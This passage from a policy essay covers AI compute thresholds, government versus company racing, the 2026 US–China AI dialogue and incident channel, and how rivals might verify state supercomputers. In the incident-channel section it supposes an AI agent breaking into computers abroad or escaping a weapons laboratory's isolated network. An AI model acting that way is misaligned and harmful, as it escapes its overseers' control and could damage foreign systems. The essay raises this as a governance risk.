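The 10²⁶ threshold would also miss much of what laboratories do. Using all the paid time on Lux for a full year would fall just below it, and the virus team's training run on Frontier was more than 3,000 times smaller. A laboratory that only runs someone else's model, like Los Alamos, does no regulated training. The plan deals well with the largest developers but would do little about the security dilemma at the weapons laboratories.

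### Companies as the main drivers

Another view is that competition between companies already drives the race, so public ownership could slow it. Companies own most of the computing power for AI. If every national laboratory switched off its AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese rivals would still compete for customers and investors.

Public machines also face constraints that company machines don't. Congress can refuse funding, as it has partly done with Genesis, and buying a supercomputer takes years. Most open-science users publish their results. A public laboratory has no quarterly revenue target and could delay a model for safety reasons without losing customers.

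But these restraints work only if the public machine replaces a private one, and Lux and Solstice are additional capacity. Companies can also use their government business to argue against regulation on patriotic grounds. Publication does nothing to restrain the users of a classified machine, who answer to fewer people than most companies do.

Events in 2026 don't fit this view very neatly either. In September, leaders of some American AI companies called for slower development and for the United States and China to coordinate safety standards. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown and emphasised its race with China. China's foreign ministry also opposed a slowdown and warned against spreading panic, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

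Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman urged caution again on 30 November. Chinese advisers then objected at a forum in Hong Kong, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most. He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

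The companies are still competing, and each would benefit from a pause that also bound its rivals. A slowdown now would leave China behind, which is enough to explain why Chinese officials oppose one. Still, the refusals to slow down show that governments are adding to the pressure from company competition, even though their laboratories have relatively few chips.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, however. In September, teams led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed it during trade talks in New York. *China Daily's Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues (2026)* described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, and the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

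The White House and China's State Council issued almost identical announcements, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and the State Council referred to AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Neither quoted passage mentions supercomputers, weapons research or inspections.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than President Biden's earlier agreement with Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

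The new agreement is rather weak. VOA reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The governments have not defined a "major" action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Like the earlier agreement, it doesn't cover weapons research.

Trump's position on AI regulation is unclear. He said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the same summit he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. That week his administration also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips abroad.

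The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for the 27th, apparently of November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the round took place.

The incident channel may be more useful than the pledge on military operations. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. A prompt call could keep officials from mistaking an accident for sabotage. But Triolo said each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share.

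Incidents on classified machines would be the hardest to disclose. If an agent escaped from a weapons laboratory's network, a warning would reveal that the laboratory ran such agents and that the network's isolation had failed. Officials might therefore stay silent about the incidents that would most alarm a rival.

### Whether rivals could verify anything

Inspectors could begin monitoring state supercomputers more easily than most software, because the machines are few and large, and governments often publish their location, owner and chips. The managers of INCITE also publish the largest awards of computing time on Frontier and Aurora. A foreign government can learn more from public sources about an ordinary year on Frontier than about a year at a company's data centre.

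Satellites can, however, easily spot private sites as large as Colossus 2. If a treaty only limited the size of training runs, ownership would hardly matter. Inspectors would need to watch the biggest sites, most of which are private, and also El Capitan, because it could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half months.

Belfield describes a way to check for undeclared training runs without reading anyone's files. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that should be free doesn't return the solution in time, it may be working on an undeclared training run. If a site claims that its chips are idle but secretly uses a tenth of them, and the auditor tests 50, the chance of finding at least one busy chip is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 percent.

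The method works much less well on a weapons computer, which runs secret simulations day and night. Its chips would respond late whether they were training a model or simulating a warhead. Inspectors would have to examine the programs to tell the difference, and the laboratory would not allow that. The IAEA has a similar limit, because its safeguards don't cover the nuclear weapons work of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would probably have no access to Los Alamos or its Chinese counterpart.

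Arms inspections have sometimes worked despite such secrecy. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Inspectors could perhaps count the chips in a classified computer in a similar way. But Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and China has never accepted similar inspections of its arsenal.

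Counting chips would also reveal little about how a finished model is used. A trillion-parameter model can run on a single node, which uses no more electricity than a few houses and can sit in any secure building. OpenAI delivered its model's weights to Los Alamos in briefcases, and inspectors at the training site would have had no reason to know where the weights went.

Governments could still exchange lists of the AI computers at their weapons laboratories, with each machine's number of chips and a general description of its purpose. Los Alamos already publishes this much about Venado. A Chinese list would be more informative than an American one, because China reports so few of its large machines, but American officials could not tell whether it was complete.
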